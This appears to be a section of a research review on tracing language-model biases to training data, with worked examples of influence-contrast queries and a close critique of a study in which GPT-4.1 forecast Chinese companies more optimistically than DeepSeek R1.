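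Even the effects of whole datasets can be hard to tell apart. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) compared models that were each trained with a different pretraining dataset left out. The choice of dataset made little difference on WinoBias, the test of gendered pronouns and occupations. The datasets may all contain similar stereotypes, so that a model would still learn them from the rest, or none of the datasets may have much effect on the test.

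For a stereotype, it therefore makes more sense to estimate the influence of a group of documents, such as all the pages from one kind of website, and then retrain the model without that group.

### Contrasting a stereotype with its opposite

The choice of query also matters. The sentence "Older workers are slow" contains a topic and a grammatical pattern as well as a stereotype, and a document can score highly by supporting any of them. Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this in their main tests by subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for the correct one:

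ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

For a stereotype, s⁺ is the stereotyped sentence and s⁻ its opposite. These scores are invented:

| Training sentence | Influence on "Older workers are slow" | Influence on "Older workers are quick" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Older workers are a growing share of the workforce" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| "The older staff were slow to learn the system" | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
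| "The older staff were quick to learn the system" | 0.15 | 0.31 | −0.16 |

With the stereotyped sentence alone as the query, the neutral sentence ranks first. The contrast almost eliminates its score and separates the other two.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested four grammar rules, and the contrast was essential for two of them, including the one about "himself". For the other two rules and for facts, the correct sentence alone gave similar rankings.

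CrowS-Pairs already contains suitable sentence pairs. An attribution method could use the difference in log probability between the two sentences in a pair as its query.

But a contrast can shift attention to whichever word differs. When Sindlinger and colleagues contrasted "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", BM25 mostly looked for sentences that mentioned France. Similarly, contrasting "slow" with "quick" could give a high score to a sentence about a slow train. One remedy would be to calculate the same contrast for younger workers and subtract it:

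[I(older, slow) − I(older, quick)] − [I(younger, slow) − I(younger, quick)]

The text about the slow train should affect both halves of the difference about equally, so its effects should cancel out, while a sentence that links slowness with older people should keep a high score. For a hiring decision, the query could be the difference between the model's log probability of selecting an applicant with an old graduation year and its log probability of selecting the same applicant with a recent one.

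### How little of this research concerns social bias

Very few attribution studies have tried to trace a social bias in a large language model to its training documents. Pan, Shi and colleagues come closest in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (2025). They planted gender-biased examples about occupations in fine-tuning data and used gradient similarity to find them, improving on existing detection methods by up to 44.1 percent. Planted examples are relatively easy to find because they are few, similar to one another and different from the rest of the data. Pretraining documents that carry a stereotype are harder to find because they are numerous, varied and similar to the text around them.

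Other studies address the question less directly. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) scored training examples by their effect on bias tests, but it tested word2vec embeddings. *f-INE* (2025), which estimates influence while accounting for randomness in training, planted 50 negative examples about each of several targets, such as Joe Biden. *DATE-LM* has a task called "toxicity/bias filtering", but the task is to find toxic and unsafe examples.

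*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) attributes bias to neurons inside a model, *BiasTrace* (2026) links it to steps in a model's written reasoning, and Yahia and colleagues traced it through checkpoints and activations. Despite what some of the titles suggest, none of these studies identifies the documents that taught the model a stereotype. No published study appears to have done so for the pretraining text of a large model and confirmed the result by retraining.

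A recent grammar experiment could serve as a template for tracing age bias. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and others (2026) removed the most influential sentences that their filters for a grammar rule had missed, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences. Researchers could rank documents by the double contrast, remove the top group from one copy of the corpus and a random group of the same size from another, and train several models on each copy. This would be affordable with models the size of a BabyLM, but they could show only whether the preference between sentences had changed.

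## Testing the training-data explanation when the data are secret

Researchers need the training text to trace a bias to documents or to retrain on an edited corpus, but the developers of most widely used models keep that text secret. Outsiders can still predict how the finished model would behave if the text had caused the bias, and test the predictions that would be unlikely to hold under other explanations.

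The value of such a test depends on the rival explanations. If R is the result, then

odds after = odds before × P(R | text is the cause) / P(R | rival is the cause)

A result that both explanations make equally likely leaves the odds unchanged, however well it fits the training-data explanation.

Economists have used this strategy on financial forecasts. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4.1's forecasts for Chinese companies were more optimistic, and they argue that the likely reason is Chinese news missing from its training text.

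### Forecasts for Chinese companies

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each forecast the share price and the earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) on December 31, 2024, for 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. They also wrote a short description of each business, and the researchers scored the description's tone with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words. According to the developers, GPT-4.1's training text ended in June 2024 and DeepSeek R1's in July. The researchers set the temperature to zero, and when they repeated the queries a week later, the new forecasts correlated above 0.95 with the first set.

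Unlike a correspondence audit, this design varies the model, so features of the companies cannot explain the average gap in the forecasts, but any difference between the models can. The researchers estimated

Y = α + β × US + controls + error

where Y is the output, and US is 1 for GPT-4.1 and 0 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-4.1's price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher on average, or 12.5 percent of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan higher, or 68 percent of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive by about 0.4 standard deviations.

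GPT-4.1 was also less accurate than DeepSeek, with price errors 1.09 yuan (12 percent) larger on average. The reported averages imply a mean forecast of about 22.0 yuan for GPT-4.1 and 19.6 for DeepSeek, compared with an actual mean of 19.3. Chinese share prices rose sharply in the second half of 2024, so GPT-4.1 was too optimistic even in a rising market.

In a conference discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Zhang (2026) calculated that DeepSeek's average price error was 8.83 yuan, more than 40 percent of the average forecast. DeepSeek therefore forecast poorly, though better than the model it was compared with. Zhang also recommends repeating the forecasts at other dates, since a result from one date could be due to luck.

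The reported errors for earnings were 68 percent larger for GPT-4.1 than for DeepSeek. Applying Zhang's calculation to them gives an average error of about 2.7 yuan for DeepSeek, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts that averaged 0.97 yuan across the two models. The size of the earnings result is therefore doubtful.

### Missing information or different processing

Cao and colleagues separate the information a model has from the way it turns a prompt into an answer and divide each into two possible causes.

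| Possible cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Chinese news was missing from GPT-4.1's training text | Adding the news to the prompt removes the gap |
| The news was in the text, but GPT-4.1 retained little of it | Adding the news removes only part of the gap |
| Post-training taught the models different responses to Chinese companies | The gap also appears for invented companies with Chinese names |
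| The models respond differently to the prompt's language or format | The gap changes with the language, search access or model version |

The next table gives GPT-4.1's average output minus DeepSeek's in each test. Prices and earnings are in yuan, except for American companies.

| Test | Price | Earnings per share | Tone | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | +2.42 | +0.40 | +0.11 | Yes |
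| Companies also listed in the US | +1.68 | +0.18 | +0.11 | Not separately tested |
| Chinese news added | −0.80 | +0.02 | +0.01 | No |
| 5,844 American companies | −0.15 | −0.10 | +0.03 | No |
| 100 invented companies | −0.23 | +0.08 | 0.00 | No |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.08 | Yes |
| Web search allowed | +0.53 | +0.10 | +0.06 | Yes |
| GPT-5 nano instead of GPT-4.1 | +1.66 | +0.18 | +0.05 | Yes |
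| Forecast for June 2025 | +1.85 | +0.32 | Not tested | Yes |

The result for American companies is good evidence that GPT-4.1 is not simply more optimistic about every company. It is weaker evidence for the missing-information explanation, because that explanation could also have fit a different result. Cao and colleagues attribute the result to DeepSeek's access to plentiful English text, possibly including output from OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek had been more optimistic about American companies, they could have explained that as the same bias in reverse.

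Companies also listed in the United States publish more in English and get more American coverage. Their gaps were 31 percent smaller for price and 55 percent smaller for earnings, which fits the missing-information explanation. But the paper does not report how many such companies there were, and they probably differ from the others in ways besides news coverage.

### Gaps in news coverage

Cao and colleagues counted articles from June 2022 to June 2024 in one database of American financial news and one of Chinese. The average company had 26.9 Chinese articles, 14.6 of them negative, and 1.7 American articles, 0.8 of them negative. In a presentation of the study, Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) give the example of Hubei Wuchangyu, which received a letter from China's securities regulator about improper accounting and misleading reports. Baidu, a Chinese search engine, returned many negative articles.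 Google News returned one article, which did not mention the letter.

They measured the difference in negative coverage of each company as

negative-news gap = (C − U) / (C + U)

where C is the number of negative Chinese articles and U the number of negative American ones. With 14 Chinese articles and one American one, the gap is 13/15, or 0.87. They calculated a positive-news gap in the same way. If GPT-4.1 lacks news that only Chinese outlets reported, it should be too optimistic where that news is bad and too pessimistic where it is good. The table shows the difference between the models that the regressions predict at each end of the scale.

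| Output and type of news | Coverage gap of 0 | Coverage gap of 1 (Chinese articles only) |
|---|---|---|
| Price, negative news | +0.31 | +3.02 |
| Price, positive news | +4.43 | −0.69 |
| Earnings, negative news | +0.30 | +0.43 |
| Earnings, positive news | +0.47 | +0.30 |

The price results are among the study's best evidence, because a general tendency toward optimism would not rise with one kind of missing news and fall with the other. Cao and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the direction of such a bias without knowing what the training text lacks. They also write that GPT-4.1 became relatively pessimistic about earnings when only Chinese outlets carried the good news, but by their estimates it was still more optimistic by 0.30 yuan.

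The coverage gap explains most of the price difference but much less of the bias in earnings and tone. The average company scored 0.35 on a combined measure of how much more negative Chinese coverage was. Each unit on this measure added 5.52 yuan to the price difference, so coverage accounts for 5.52 × 0.35 = 1.93 yuan of the total 2.42 yuan difference, or 80 percent. The same calculation gives 17 percent for earnings and 5 percent for tone.

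Company size may account for some of the pattern, because American journalists mostly cover large, well-known Chinese companies. The regressions adjust for the effect of size on forecasts in general, but not for any effect of size on the difference between the models. At least three quarters of the companies had a negative-news gap of 1, so the test mostly compares them with a minority that had American coverage or no negative news. The databases also do not show what either developer used for training.

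### What adding the news can show

In their most direct test, Cao and colleagues added summaries of all available Chinese articles about a company to the prompt. GPT-4.1's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan and its earnings forecasts by 0.38, while DeepSeek's hardly changed. The remaining differences between the models were not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for price runs from about −2.5 to +0.9 yuan, so a sizeable gap in the opposite direction is still possible. The two analyses of tone give different results, with one leaving a difference of +0.01 and the other implying −0.28.

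Cao and colleagues argue that if GPT-4.1 had learned the news weakly, what it had already learned would have weakened the articles' effect, and part of the gap would have remained. Since the gap disappeared, they conclude that the news was probably missing from the training text.

This step is weak because a prompt can override what a model has learned. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on prominent American stocks in *Your AI, Not Your View*. The models had presumably seen plenty of text about these stocks, but they reversed almost every decision when the prompt contained only arguments against their preferred choice. They reversed far fewer when the prompt also contained supporting arguments, although GPT-4.1 remained relatively responsive. The Chinese news was also mixed, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it makes a complete correction less surprising for information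 that GPT-4.1 had already seen.

Suppose the gap would close with probability 0.9 if the news had been missing from the training data, and 0.6 if GPT-4.1 had learned it weakly. Seeing the gap close would then multiply the odds that the news was missing rather than weakly learned by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

The mostly negative articles may also have lowered the forecasts through their tone, without supplying the facts that GPT-4.1 lacked. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, a 2026 working paper on financial advice, reports that irrelevant positive images made models choose a risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, while barely changing their estimates of whether it was a good one.

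The standard errors, which depend on how much the results vary between industries, also point to a general downward shift. They were 0.72 yuan for the original price gap, 0.77 after the news and 0.06 for the change. GPT-4.1's forecasts therefore fell by similar amounts in most large industries, even though the original gap varied widely between them. If the articles had filled in missing knowledge, the forecasts should have fallen most where the gap was largest.

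DeepSeek's average price forecast changed by just 0.002 yuan. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the news was already in its training data, but DeepSeek may instead have given the articles little weight.

A correction can work without reversing the original cause. For example, a one-line instruction removed the approval gap in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage audit, but this does not show what caused the gap. The news experiment does show that Chinese articles can correct GPT-4.1's average forecast, which is useful to an investor whatever the cause.

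Researchers could learn more by adding articles about a different company that are just as long and negative. If the forecasts fell as much, the missing facts could not be the reason. They could also use an open model with a searchable training corpus and compare the effects of articles inside and outside that corpus.

Two of the other tests are less conclusive than they look. Writing the prompt in Mandarin reduced the price gap by 37 percent without adding any news, so GPT-4.1 may have learned some of the Chinese information after all and used it less when the prompt was in English. Web search reduced the gap by 78 percent, but both models came out in 2025, so a search could have found the actual share price. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that searches can bring later information into a supposed forecast, and note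 that models sometimes know about events after their stated cutoff dates. DeepSeek's greater accuracy could therefore come partly from later training text.

### One model from each country

Zhang asks whether other American and Chinese models would show the same difference. This may be the most important objection, since GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 differ in much more than their training text. DeepSeek R1, for example, reasons in writing before it answers, and GPT-4.1 does not. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model from the same company, reduced the price gap by 31 percent and the earnings gap by 55 percent. Those reductions are as large as the reductions for companies also listed in the United States, which the researchers count as evidence for missing information.

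Zhang also suggests that DeepSeek may have adapted to Chinese investors through its users, while ChatGPT had less contact with them. The experiment with invented companies tests whether a Chinese name alone makes GPT-4.1 optimistic, and even with only 100 companies, the results exclude price and earnings gaps as large as the original ones. But it cannot rule out adaptation through users, because a model that has learned to interpret bad news about real companies differently has no news to interpret when the company is invented.

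Zhang asks how the models could make meaningful forecasts for nonexistent companies, and whether such forecasts undermine the role of company-specific information. They probably don't, because a model without information can guess a typical share price, and two equally uninformed models may well make similar guesses.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) tested 14 models and traced their geopolitical preferences, which tend to favour the developer's country, to post-training. Such a preference looks unlikely to have affected the financial forecasts, because it should have made DeepSeek the more optimistic model about Chinese companies, and DeepSeek was not.

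Studying companies under American sanctions, as Zhang proposes, would be a stronger test of the missing-information explanation. American outlets might report bad news about these companies that Chinese outlets leave out, in which case DeepSeek should give higher forecasts than GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1's forecasts were still higher, that would cast doubt on Cao and colleagues' explanation.

Cao and colleagues also compared human analysts before and after ChatGPT's release. Analysts in the United States became more optimistic about Chinese companies' earnings relative to analysts in China, by 0.4 percent of the share price. The researchers do not know which analysts used ChatGPT and call the evidence only suggestive.

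### Preferences among sectors and company sizes

Lee and colleagues looked for investment preferences by giving models equally balanced arguments. They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for five years. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each stock, all predicting a price change of 5 percent. Each model made ten decisions per stock, with the arguments in random order, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times. The score is

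π = (buy − sell) / (buy + sell)

so seven decisions to buy and three to sell give 0.4.

Technology had the highest average score in five of the six models. All six favoured the largest quarter of companies over smaller ones, and preferred arguments for betting against recent price movements over arguments for following them. GPT-4.1 scored 0.13 for technology and −0.23 for makers of everyday consumer goods. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.64 and 0.92 in every sector, so it leaned much more towards buying American stocks than GPT-4.1 did. Cao and colleagues found no such difference in forecasts for American companies, although they used a different DeepSeek model. The model that seems more optimistic may therefore vary with the task.

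Lee and colleagues attribute the preferences for technology and large companies to popularity, because the training text probably mentions these companies more often and in more detail. They did not count mentions in any corpus. Another possible cause is that Gemini wrote more persuasive arguments for buying technology stocks, even though every argument predicted the same price change. The models may also have learned from post-training or from accurate reports that large companies are safer investments.

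An open model would allow a better test. Researchers could count how often its training corpus mentions each company, then check whether the count predicts the model's choices among companies of similar size and past performance. They would also need arguments from several sources.

### Country of origin as a stand-in for training text

Cao and colleagues plausibly assume that DeepSeek trained on more Chinese news than GPT-4.1 did, but a developer's country is a poor guide to what its models learned. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral values and compared the models' answers with those of people in both countries. One survey covers concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other, part of the World Values Survey, asks whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified.

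The researchers put each set of answers on a common scale, so that only the relative ratings mattered, and measured the cosine similarity between models and people. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap in similarity was about 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones. On the other survey, the developer's country made no detectable difference to the gap. Writing the questions in Chinese or telling the models that they were Chinese narrowed the gap only slightly.

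Haslett and colleagues cannot say why, because the developers do not disclose their training data. They suggest that Chinese developers also rely on large amounts of English web text, and perhaps on the output of American models. Post-training that emphasises harmlessness could have a similar effect, since the American participants and the models both gave unusually high ratings to statements about caring for others.

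*Location Not Found* (2026) reports a similar pattern in factual answers. It tested 32 models, including several Chinese ones, on questions whose answers depend on the country. The models gave the American answer 50 percent of the time, although American answers made up only 26 percent of the answers in the data.

These results do not refute Cao and colleagues, because a Chinese model could learn American values from English text and still contain more information about a small manufacturer in Hubei. But researchers cannot infer a model's values from what information it contains, or the reverse, and they cannot use a model's Chinese origin to measure how much Chinese text it was trained on.

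Comparing a model's answers across prompt languages is not a reliable test either. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty. If Chinese web text were the only source of bias, Chinese models should do worse in Chinese, but DeepSeek passed five of ten questions in Chinese and only one in English. The study attributes this to deliberate tuning for foreign audiences. The scores count against the simplest training-data explanation but cannot show what the developers intended.

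A more direct approach is to estimate which texts a model has seen. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimate how likely it is that a prompt appeared in a model's training corpus, then test whether forecasts are more accurate when that likelihood is higher. Researchers could estimate this likelihood for Chinese news articles and check whether GPT-4.1's optimism is greatest for companies whose bad news it seems not to have seen. Such methods usually need the probabilities a model assigns to the words of an existing text, which many developers of closed models do not provide.
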